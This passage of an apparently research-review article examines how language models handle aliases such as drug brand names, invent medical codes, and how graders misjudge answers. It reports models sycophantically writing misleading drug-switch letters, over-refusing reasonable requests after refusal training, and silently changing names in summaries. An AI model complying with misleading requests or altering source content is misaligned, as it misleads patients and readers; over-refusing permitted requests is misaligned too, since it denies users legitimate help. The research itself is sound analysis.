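| Phi-3 Medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is hard to believe, since the model is older and weaker than GPT-4o. The researchers may have run or scored some of the commercial models incorrectly. Some of the drops are also small in absolute terms. GPT-4o answered 7 fewer questions correctly on MedQA and 14 fewer on MedMCQA, while Llama 3 70B answered 9 and 40 fewer. The pattern across the open models is more convincing than the result for any one commercial model.

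Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the exam questions during training and remembered them with the generic names. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for runs of eight tokens from the questions and found overlaps for 99% of the MedQA test questions but only 34% of those from MedMCQA.

Most models lost more on MedMCQA than on MedQA, even though MedQA has more overlap with the training data. One would expect the opposite if memorised questions caused the fragility. Gallifant and colleagues argue that the heavier contamination explains why MedQA scores fell less, presumably because a model can recognise a familiar question even with a changed drug name. That is possible, but contamination would then be hiding the fragility on MedQA, not causing it. They also tested a model trained only on Dolma, which lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. However,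 its MedQA score was 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

The form of the questions may matter more. MedQA questions tend to be long patient histories, which makes a chance match of eight tokens more likely. A long history also provides other clues when the model doesn't recognise a drug, whereas a short question may depend entirely on the drug's name.

Brand names are also much rarer in training text. In Dolma, the median brand name appeared 698 times, compared with 136,682 times for the median generic name. Those counts seem to cover the wider list of candidates, so the gap may be smaller for the 525 final pairs. Brand names lack the standard endings that help models guess a drug's class. Either difference could lower accuracy even if the model had not memorised any exam questions.

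Memorisation may still play some part. Two versions of Llama 3 8B with further medical training lost 14 and 15 points after the swap, compared with 7 for the original, which is consistent with overfitting to the exams. But with brand names, both versions scored well above the original model, at 66% and 70% compared with 53%, so some of what they had learned carried over to the new names.

A separate test on cancer drugs covered GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4o matched brand and generic names with about 95% to 97% accuracy, depending on the direction. The models were less consistent when they had to associate drug names with other words. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 43% higher odds of linking a drug to effectiveness under its brand name than its generic name, and 76% higher odds of calling it free of side effects. This doesn't show that GPT-4o had the same bias. All three models scored below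 26% at detecting drug interactions with either kind of name, so unfamiliar names weren't the main problem on that task.

A newer test shows more clearly what can make a model less dependent on names. In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to predict whether two drugs interact. They then replaced both drug names with DrugBank synonyms in 556 test pairs. They excluded abbreviations, code numbers and synonyms that looked too much like the original name, so the test used large name changes.

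| What the prompt contained | Same answer after renaming | Ranking score, original names | Ranking score, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug names only | 73% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Names and facts about each drug | 85% | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random interacting pair as riskier than a random pair with no recorded interaction. Guessing would give 0.5. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so 73% agreement is not high. The facts, such as which enzymes process a drug, stayed the same when the names changed. Liang and colleagues take the better result as evidence that these facts make the answer depend on the drug rather than on the spelling of its name. The result doesn't show that the model had learned the names were equivalent, since it could have relied on the facts and made little use of either name.

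### Knowing that two names match

A model can fail with an alias because it doesn't know which entity the alias refers to, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. More training text about the alias might fix the first problem but not the second.

Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether names matched, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" The model said yes to 33% of the true matches and correctly said no to 71% of the false ones, an average of 52%, which is barely better than guessing. It said no about as often whether the names matched or not, so it may have been bad at this kind of question rather than lacking the links between names. Some of the false matches are also doubtful, because the researchers made them partly by changing one random character, and a misspelling with another wrong letter can still be a misspelling of the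 same name.

Larger models are much better than smaller ones at matching a drug's brand and generic names. In the RABBITS study, the larger open models and the commercial ones picked the right match from a list more than 97% of the time, yet most of them lost accuracy when the exam used brand names. This may be partly because recognising the right name in a list is easier than recalling it unaided.

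Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two names referred to the same drug, so the advice made little sense, and the match should have changed how the models responded. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B for 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times.

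When the prompt said that refusing was allowed, GPT-4o refused 31 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. When the prompt also told them to recall how the two names were related, each refused 47 and explained why. These models evidently had the knowledge but didn't apply it until the prompt told them to. With both hints, Llama 3 8B refused 33 requests outright but gave no correct explanation, so a refusal alone isn't good evidence that a model has connected the names.

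The original letters don't prove that the models failed to connect the names either. Chen and colleagues attribute the letters to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. A model may have detected the problem and complied anyway. The request is also less illogical than they suggest, because a brand-name pill can contain different inactive ingredients or come from a bad batch.

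Training on 300 such requests with good refusals made the smaller models far more likely to refuse. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training set, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and 79 of those gave the right reason. The trained models also refused more requests that used other kinds of alias, such as writers' pen names. However, on 20 reasonable requests, including some based on real drug recalls, the trained GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 and Llama 3 8B with only 12.

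Answering a factual question about a renamed entity may require a hidden extra step. To say what Jack Back does for a living, a model may have to get from "Jack Back" to David Guetta and from Guetta to "DJ". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested whether Llama 3 8B could combine two facts without writing down the middle step. The researchers taught it invented facts that linked fictional people to real things, then asked about those things by referring only to their links to the people. The model answered some of these questions correctly, so it could combine a new link with something it already knew, but not reliably.

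RedirectQA's short answers left no room for a model to first state which entity an alias refers to. A model that writes out its reasoning could do this, so RedirectQA's results may overstate how often current reasoning models would fail with the same aliases.

A tester can tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking three questions about the same item: what the fact is under the canonical name, whether the two names refer to the same thing, and what the fact is under the alias. If only the last answer is wrong, the model probably had both pieces of information but failed to combine them. Gallifant and colleagues tested all three abilities but published a separate average for each, so their results don't show how many of the lost exam questions involved a drug whose two names the model could match.

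## How do failures to match names produce hallucinations?

Failing to recognise an alias can lead to a hallucination, though it isn't one in itself. Hallucinations involving names can arise from a missed match, a false merge or an invented identifier.

### Missed matches, false merges and invented identifiers

When a model fails to connect a name with an entity it knows about, it gives a plausible guess instead. Pythia-12B knew David Guetta's occupation but called "Jack Back", his alias, an actor. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) examines such guesses by asking models for facts about made-up subjects, where the correct response is to decline. The models' invented answers included "Scorpius" and "United States". The proposed explanation is that, for some types of fact, models use much the same mathematical step to get from any subject's internal vector to the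 answer, and this step produces an answer even when the subject is unknown. The types of fact that fit this pattern best also had the most plausible inventions.

In a false merge, the model treats two entities as one and gives one of them the other's facts. Olmo did something like this when it attributed the mechanism of naphazoline to antazoline, a drug whose name has the same ending. Shared names also cause false merges. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rewrites a sentence about George Washington crossing the Delaware and adds a remark about the city of Washington. The paper also gives an example of a missed match, a rewritten news item in which IBM and International Business Machines seem to be two companies.

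A model matching names can miss a correct match or propose a wrong one, and avoiding one error can make the other more common. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had ten older models match entries between ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts. In one example about research conferences, the entry "Chair" should have matched "Chairman". GPT-4o got this right, GPT-4o mini found no match, and Llama 3 8B chose "Conference Chair". On a pair of anatomy catalogues, the GPT, Claude and Qwen models tended to miss matches, while the Gemma and GLM models tended to propose extra ones. Most of the wrong matches were related to the right entry, which makes them hard to spot. Qiang and colleagues also count missed matches as hallucinations, though a model that finds no match may not have stated anything false.

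An invented identifier is a code that looks as if it comes from a database but doesn't exist there. A model can produce one even if it recognizes which entity a name refers to, because it can learn about a disease without learning its catalogue number.

### Why a model guesses when it could decline

Chatbots often decline to answer questions about people they don't recognise. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for the internal signal behind these refusals in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

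Researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature.

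These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering also required adding a vector about twice the size of the model's own vector at that layer, so the resulting refusals may exaggerate the feature's normal influence. Removing the direction, a gentler intervention, also supports the conclusion that the feature influences refusals.

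Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model seems to treat a name as unfamiliar by default, and features for familiar entities suppress that default. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but began to invent an answer after the researchers added an internal signal of familiarity.

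Neither experiment was designed to test aliases, but both suggest that an alias is most likely to cause a hallucination when it seems familiar but doesn't lead the model to the right facts. A chat model has some chance of declining to answer if the name is completely unfamiliar, but a name that seems familiar may suppress that refusal and leave the model to guess. Pythia-12B had little chance of declining either way, because it had no training as a chatbot and every solved example in its RedirectQA prompts gave an answer.

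### Medical codes that don't exist

Invented identifiers are easier to count than other hallucinations because software can check whether a code is in the database. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) did this in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* for SNOMED CT, an international catalogue that gives each clinical concept a number, such as 38341003 for high blood pressure. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all now have successors, using 272 hospital discharge summaries, with 68 reserved for testing.

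The models worked in four set-ups. In one, they received the summary and a list of phrases, and only had to supply the codes. In another, they also had to find the phrases. A harder version required the exact character positions of each phrase as well. In the last, the model found the phrases, a search program retrieved five candidate concepts for each, and the model chose among them. The table gives the share of codes that weren't in the current US edition of SNOMED CT, first among all the codes a model wrote and then among its distinct codes:

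| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| Model finds phrases | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Model finds phrases and positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Invented codes make up a smaller share of all the codes a model writes than of its distinct codes, because models repeat real codes often, while most invented codes appear only a few times. Suppose a model writes the correct code for high blood pressure 90 times and ten invented codes once each. Only 10% of all its codes are invented, but 10 of its 11 distinct codes are, or 91%. The share of all codes better indicates how many entries in a patient's record would be invented. The study's headline range of 20% to 55% is the share of distinct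 codes.

The prompts may have caused some of the invented codes. Of the three prompts used without retrieval, only the one that asked for character positions gave the models a fallback code, nine zeros, for uncertain cases. The other two required a code for every phrase, so a model that followed them strictly had to guess whenever it couldn't identify the right code. The rates may therefore overstate how often these models would invent codes if they could leave a blank.

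Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they relabelled the summaries with its own software. Claude Haiku 4.5 then reviewed the new labels and rejected 13% of them. The researchers combined the rest with the original labels, giving the new ones priority where they overlapped. They acknowledge that this favours their product, which scored far above every other system.

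Since a code is either in the catalogue or not, the conflict of interest matters much less for the rate of invented codes than for accuracy. In one printed example, the label for a creatinine result changed from "Creatinine measurement" to "Creatinine measurement, serum", so a model that agreed with the original label would now be wrong.

### The check digit and the harder errors

Most of the invented codes are easy to detect. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which a fixed formula calculates from the digits before it. The formula catches any change to a single digit, so if someone mistypes 38341003 as 38351003, the final 3 is no longer correct. Models write codes one token at a time and are unlikely to do this calculation. They will usually get the check digit right only if they have memorised the whole code.

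The published tables imply that 96% to 99% of the distinct non-existent codes broke a formatting rule, and by far the most common fault was a wrong check digit. The study's conclusion gives the share that broke a rule as "roughly one-third", which doesn't match the tables. That figure is probably a share of all distinct codes instead of the non-existent ones, since badly formed codes made up about 36% of all distinct codes on average without retrieval.

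A random check digit would be right one time in ten, yet only 1% to 4% of the non-existent codes were well formed. A likely reason is that some invented codes that pass the check happen to belong to another concept. The study would count these as real codes, and software that only looks for non-existent codes would miss them.

Real but wrong codes are also more common than non-existent ones. The results for supplied phrases imply this breakdown:

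| Model | Matches the label | Real code, different from the label | Code doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

Some codes in the middle column are reasonable alternatives, like the two creatinine codes. But a seriously wrong code would be in the same column. It would also have a valid check digit and appear in the catalogue, so someone has to compare the code's meaning with the text.

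Outdated codes are another error that a check digit can't catch. Without retrieval, about 4% to 5% of each model's distinct codes were real but no longer active, in addition to the non-existent ones. The models also used codes from extensions maintained by organisations such as Britain's National Health Service and the American health company Kaiser Permanente. Such a code can be valid in one hospital's system but missing from another's.

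### Common abbreviations, uncommon codes

All three models invented codes most often for short laboratory abbreviations, and the abbreviations were mostly the same for each model. They included MCV, the average size of red blood cells, and RDW, which measures how much that size varies. These are routine entries in a blood count, and any of the models could probably explain them.

GPT-5.2's mistakes support that guess. It often gave codes from other catalogues, such as LOINC, which covers laboratory tests. For MCV it sometimes wrote 787-2, the correct LOINC code for that measurement, so it had linked the abbreviation to the right measurement but given an identifier from the wrong catalogue. At other times it gave the LOINC code for tumour size. The Claude models more often wrote numbers that resembled SNOMED CT codes, or real codes that were out of date.

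The models also invented codes for phrases that had valid ones. Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases that produced the most invented codes in each test. In tests where the models had to find the phrases themselves, 50% to 81% of these phrases had a label somewhere in the data, so a suitable code was available. The share with a valid code is probably higher, because the labels exclude medicines. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, one of GPT-5.2's five worst phrases, has a SNOMED CT code but no label in this dataset.

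Models invented codes for rare concepts only slightly more often than for common ones. Born and colleagues estimated how common each concept is by running their software on 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its rate of invented codes was −0.04, so frequency accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the exact phrase had no significant effect. More specific concepts led to slightly more invented codes, with a correlation of 0.09.

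Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of all 18,988 terms in a catalogue of symptoms and other abnormalities, and of 4,023 terms for parts of cells. The best predictors of a correct answer were how often the identifier appeared in research papers and how often experts had used the term to describe a disease or protein. The models gave the right identifier for less than half a percent of the terms that experts had never used this way.

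The statistical model classified 93% to 95% of the symptom results correctly, but the language models failed on about 91% of those terms, so always predicting failure would have been almost as accurate. The statistical model also gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 95% of the time, which is better evidence that it can tell them apart.

The two studies are easier to reconcile when the familiarity of a term is separated from the familiarity of its identifier:

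| | Symptoms and abnormalities | Parts of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers containing the term | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average number containing the identifier | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o's accuracy | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy | 9.3% | 16.7% |

The symptom terms are much more common in research papers, but their identifiers are rarer and the models have learned them less well. Blood-count abbreviations are probably an extreme case, because they are common in hospital notes but people rarely write a SNOMED CT code next to them. Born and colleagues measured how often concepts and phrases appear in such notes, which is weak evidence of how often the codes appeared in a model's training data.

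The studies also measured different failures. Hier and colleagues counted any incorrect identifier, but Born and colleagues' correlation covered only codes that don't exist, so it left out cases where a model gave a rare concept a real but wrong code. Born and colleagues also took all their concepts from actual patient summaries, which excludes many of the obscure terms on which Hier and colleagues' models did worst. A direct test would be to count how often each SNOMED CT code appears beside its name in a model's training text and compare that with how often the model gets the code right.

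Hier and colleagues also found that symptom identifiers starting with three zeros were easier for the models. They suggest that the software splits these numbers into more predictable tokens. Low numbers may also belong to older terms that have had more time to appear in print, though the effect remained when the analysis accounted for how often experts had used each term.

### Correcting what the source says

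Recognising an entity can also cause a hallucination. If a student writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, a faithful summary should repeat the mistake or point it out. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model changes the description to a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period without noting the correction. The new statement is true, but the student didn't write it. A teacher who reads only the summary wouldn't learn of the error, and a similar correction to a medical record could hide a mistake that affects a patient.

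To measure unwanted corrections, Li and colleagues replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had models summarise the altered text. One replacement method added random noise to the numerical representation of a name and chose the nearest word in another model's vocabulary. The other used GPT-4o to pick a false but plausible replacement, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They counted an unwanted correction when a summary included the original name and not the replacement.

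The published rates are low, partly because summaries leave out most names. They are much higher as a share of the cases where the summary used either name:

| Model | Random noise: all names | Random noise: names used | GPT-4o's choice: all names | GPT-4o's choice: names used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
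| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

Larger models made more unwanted corrections, probably because they have stored more facts that could override the text. The higher rates with random noise may have a less worrying cause, since that method replaces even a long name with a single vocabulary entry, which can look like a typing error that a helpful editor would fix.

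Li and colleagues also report that, when summarizing passages, GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of names in the first quarter of a passage and 1.0% in the last. Much of that difference arises because summaries use more names from the beginning. Among the names that the summaries used, GPT-4o corrected about 41% of those from the first quarter and 21% of those from the last. When it rephrased the passages instead of shortening them, it corrected 18.0% of all names in the first quarter and 13.7% in the last.

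Some corrections may not have come from the model's memory. If a name occurred several times in a passage and the original remained in a later sentence, the model could have copied it from there. When Li and colleagues excluded repeated names, GPT-4o's rate for the first quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7% with the replacements GPT-4o had chosen.

Adding a short instruction to use only the given text, not the model's own knowledge, roughly halved unwanted corrections for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. This is an easy precaution when a summary has to reflect what a document says, but it is the wrong instruction when the user wants the facts checked.

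### Retrieval and lookup

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes in Born and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 produced none and each Claude model produced one. This is expected, because the model only had to copy a code from a list of five. The search program could still supply five wrong candidates, or the model could choose a wrong code when the right one was listed.

Accuracy therefore remained low. The main measure was the overlap between the text the model labelled with a code and the text the reference labelled with the same code, averaged over concepts. With retrieval, the three models scored 12% to 15%. They scored 41% to 45% on a looser measure that gives partial credit for similar concepts, so many of the wrong concepts were close to the correct ones.

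Born and colleagues argue that retrieval severely reduced recall, the share of labelled items that the models found. For Opus 4.6, recall fell from 55% to 25%. But the 55% is higher than the model's 45% accuracy when it was given every phrase in advance, so it probably counts phrases found rather than correct codes. If so, the two recall figures aren't comparable. The overlap measure does depend on the code. All three models scored only 5% to 9% on it when they found the phrases and recalled the codes themselves, and retrieval improved those scores.

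One likely reason for the remaining errors is that the search index contained only the canonical name of each concept. An abbreviation like "MCV" bears little resemblance to a full medical name, so the right concept may not have been among the five candidates. In that case, the search program missed the match before the language model could choose it. Adding synonyms and abbreviations to the index or retrieving more candidates would probably help, but neither would settle what an ambiguous abbreviation means.

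KIRI, an open system that looks phrases up in a dictionary, scored 50% on the overlap measure and cannot invent codes. The comparison somewhat favors KIRI because Born and colleagues trained it on summaries with the new labels, while the language models had no such training. Even so, a general model with five search results is not the best available tool for this task.

A database lookup is useful even if a language model chooses the codes. It can reject every non-existent or inactive code, which makes the check digit unnecessary when the full catalogue is available, and display the canonical name of each accepted code next to the original phrase. A reviewer who sees "MCV" beside the name of a tumour measurement can spot the error at once, whereas most people wouldn't recognise the code number alone. Errors are harder to spot when codes have similar names, such as those for the same measurement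 in blood and in serum.

Hier and colleagues recommend that researchers print identifiers next to terms in their papers, so that the pairs appear more often in future models' training data. This could help with widely used terms, but models would still learn outdated identifiers along with current ones.

### Training without names

Another approach is to stop the model from memorising facts about named entities. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but could get a different one in another document. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and supporting documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

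Researchers trained matched pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, one model on ordinary text and the other on anonymised text. In a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, the ordinary model correctly answered 27.3% of a set of factual questions without documents, while the anonymised model answered 2.1%. When a search program supplied Wikipedia passages, the anonymised model did better, scoring 44.9% against 35.7% on one set of questions and 63.4% against 52.8% on another. It also declined to answer more often. When the models could choose whether to search, the share of unsupported answers on the first set was 21.5% for the ordinary model and 13.2% for the anonymised one.

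Randomly masking the training text helped much less, so the benefit seems to come from hiding names in particular. But the models were very small by current standards, and Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned them separately for each benchmark, so it's unclear whether a large general-purpose model would benefit in the same way.

The method has a serious weakness with aliases. It generally gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, because the software doesn't identify which names refer to the same person. If a question uses one form and the supporting document uses the other, the model treats them as two unrelated people unless the text makes the connection clear. An ordinary model might have matched the names. Anonymised training could therefore reduce guesses from memory but cause new missed matches, unless another program links the aliases first.

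Cohen and colleagues' method would probably do little to prevent invented medical codes. They left numbers in the training text, and their list of entity types covers people, places and organisations but not diseases or laboratory tests. A sentence that pairs high blood pressure with the code 38341003 could pass through unchanged, and the model could learn the code as imperfectly as before.

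## When is a reported hallucination only a scoring error?

Testers count hallucinations with a grader, usually a short program or another language model, that compares each answer with the right one. Like the tested model, the grader has to match names, so it can also miss a match or treat two different things as the same. Medical codes largely avoid this problem because software can look them up, but most answers are ordinary text.

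### Three graders for one question

Suppose a test asks which city is home to the headquarters of the United Nations, and the answer key has "New York City". Exact match accepts only that string. An alias list accepts any answer that contains one of several names, here "New York City", "New York" or "NY", and ignores capital letters. A model judge reads the question, the key and the answer, then decides whether the answer matches the key. In this invented example, they might grade five answers as follows:

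| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Alias list | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New York City" | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "New York" | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| "The Big Apple" | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| "Albany" | No | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| "A big city on the US East Coast" | Too vague | Rejects | Rejects | May accept |

The alias list causes both kinds of error. It lacks "The Big Apple", and it accepts "Albany" because that name ends in "ny". Matching only whole words would rule out "Albany" but still accept "Albany, NY". A longer list misses fewer correct answers but may add more short names that match by accident. The judge needs no list, but if it is lenient, it may accept an answer too vague to be right.

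Grading errors do the most damage when they are more common for one version of a question. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly whichever name they use for an entity, but is more likely to answer with an alias when the question contains one. If the grader rejects 5% of the correct answers to the original questions and 15% of those to the renamed ones, measured accuracy falls from 66.5% to 59.5%. Grading errors cause the entire drop, and McNemar's test can't detect this because it assumes the grades are correct.

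A grader can also mistake what an answer is about. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that are not supposed to exist. In 327 of the responses it had counted as hallucinations, the model replaced the concept's name with a variant that appears in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Some of these responses may correctly describe a real thing with a very similar name. As a check, the researchers recalculated the hallucination rates without the concepts that had such variants.

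### Does a better grader make models look more stable?

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the answers, and also graded them with traditional rules where these existed.

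They also ranked the models under each template and compared the rankings for every pair of templates. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Benchmark | Traditional rule | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Most probable option | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Most probable option | 0.42 | 0.74 |
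| GPQA Diamond | Most probable option | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap with the key | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Simplified expressions | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows cover the same four open models under both graders. With only four models, the rank correlation is coarse, since swapping two adjacent models lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

The paper's best-known result is the improvement on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The traditional rule took the option with the highest probability, while the judge graded the models' written answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the models write their answers. Under the old rule, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. With the judge, the paper gives a range of 17 points and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. These figures can't both be right, because 12 results with that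 range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The range was probably 1.7 points.

On MATH, the rules did as well as the judge because the software simplified each expression before comparing it with the answer key. A program can calculate that 1/2 equals 0.5, but it needs a good list of aliases to match "The Big Apple" to New York City.

Human graders checked one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the templates matter little. However, on about a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. A few of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, although greedy decoding should have kept that low. Better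 grading removed most of the swings in average accuracy, but many individual answers still flipped between right and wrong.

### How steady is the judge?

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, reply that a judge may itself be sensitive to wording. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated the prompts unchanged, then subtracted each judge's agreement across these repeats from its agreement across the two wordings.

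If the judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other, the expected value of this measure for one item is

Σ p_k q_k − ½ (Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²) = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

This can never be positive, so any change in the judge's probabilities causes some loss. The size of the loss is therefore more informative than whether it differs from zero. If a judge answers "yes" 90% of the time with one wording and 70% with the other, the loss is 4 percentage points. The average losses were:

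| Task | Loss of agreement |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of less than 2 points as unimportant. After allowing for similarities between judges from the same company, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above 2 points. The coherence loss fell to 7.4 points when they merged the five-point ratings into "high" and "low", so much of the loss came from the scale. On the truth task, Llama 3 8B lost 11.4 points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3.0 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6.

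Those judges had to decide whether a statement was true without an answer key. Comparing a short answer with a key should be easier, so the losses would probably be smaller for name matching. The researchers published all the templates, but nobody independently checked that both instructions in each pair required exactly the same judgement.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a larger effect of wording with two older judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Each judge chose the better of two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict. Yagubyan also tried a second wording of the instructions on ten of the tasks, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. One or two of these changes would probably have occurred by chance, because a majority of 20 verdicts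 sometimes differs from a majority of 50. Yagubyan also deliberately paired responses of similar quality, and choosing between them is usually harder than deciding whether "NYC" means New York City.

### Rereading older robustness results

Older studies that used strict string matching or option probabilities may have overstated how often rewording made models fail. The test by Fastowski and colleagues could make a related error, because it counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer. A higher temperature makes a less common name more likely, so some facts may have been counted as broken when the model had only switched to another correct name. At the highest temperatures, runaway text probably caused more of the failures than these switches did.

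String matching can exaggerate a model's sensitivity, but it can also understate it when accidental matches hide real failures. Other researchers can regrade the models' answers if a study has published them, but they would have to rerun a study that recorded only option probabilities.

For a new test, a person can read a sample of answers to both versions of the questions without knowing which version produced each answer. Flips are especially worth checking, because a grading error on just one of the two answers creates a false flip. The earlier invented example with 1,000 questions has 160 flipped pairs to check. The sample should also include some unchanged pairs, because checking only flips would miss cases where the grader wrongly gave both answers the same grade.

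### Disagreement between several answers

Some hallucination detectors work without an answer key. They sample several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers disagree, on the theory that a model that doesn't know the answer will guess differently each time. A common measure is entropy, calculated with the same formula as the Factual Robustness Score but using the share of answers in each group and natural logarithms.

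Suppose ten answers to the United Nations question include "NYC" four times, "New York City" three times and "New York" three times. If each string is its own group, the entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The maximum for three groups is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, so the detector would treat this correct answer almost as if the model were guessing evenly among three cities. If the software groups the answers by meaning, there is only one group, and the entropy, called semantic entropy, is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

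Now suppose the model answers "Albany" all ten times. The entropy is zero with either kind of grouping, so the detector misses the error. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested detectors on seven datasets and found that this problem is common. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated.

Some of those groups may have contained answers that disagreed. The software grouped answers by the similarity of their vectors, and a summary with one wrong figure has nearly the same vector as the correct one. The 99% came from summaries of invented financial texts with similar names and figures. On GPT-5.4's answers to this dataset, ordinary semantic entropy had a ranking score of 0.49, no better than guessing. A measure that used the exact similarities instead of groups scored 0.75. The sampled answers must therefore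 have differed in a useful way that the grouping hid.

Token probabilities can also help when all the answers agree. On six of the seven datasets, token uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers. But the model was still confident in many errors that it repeated consistently, since 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had less token uncertainty than the median correct answer.

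### Errors that survive every rewording

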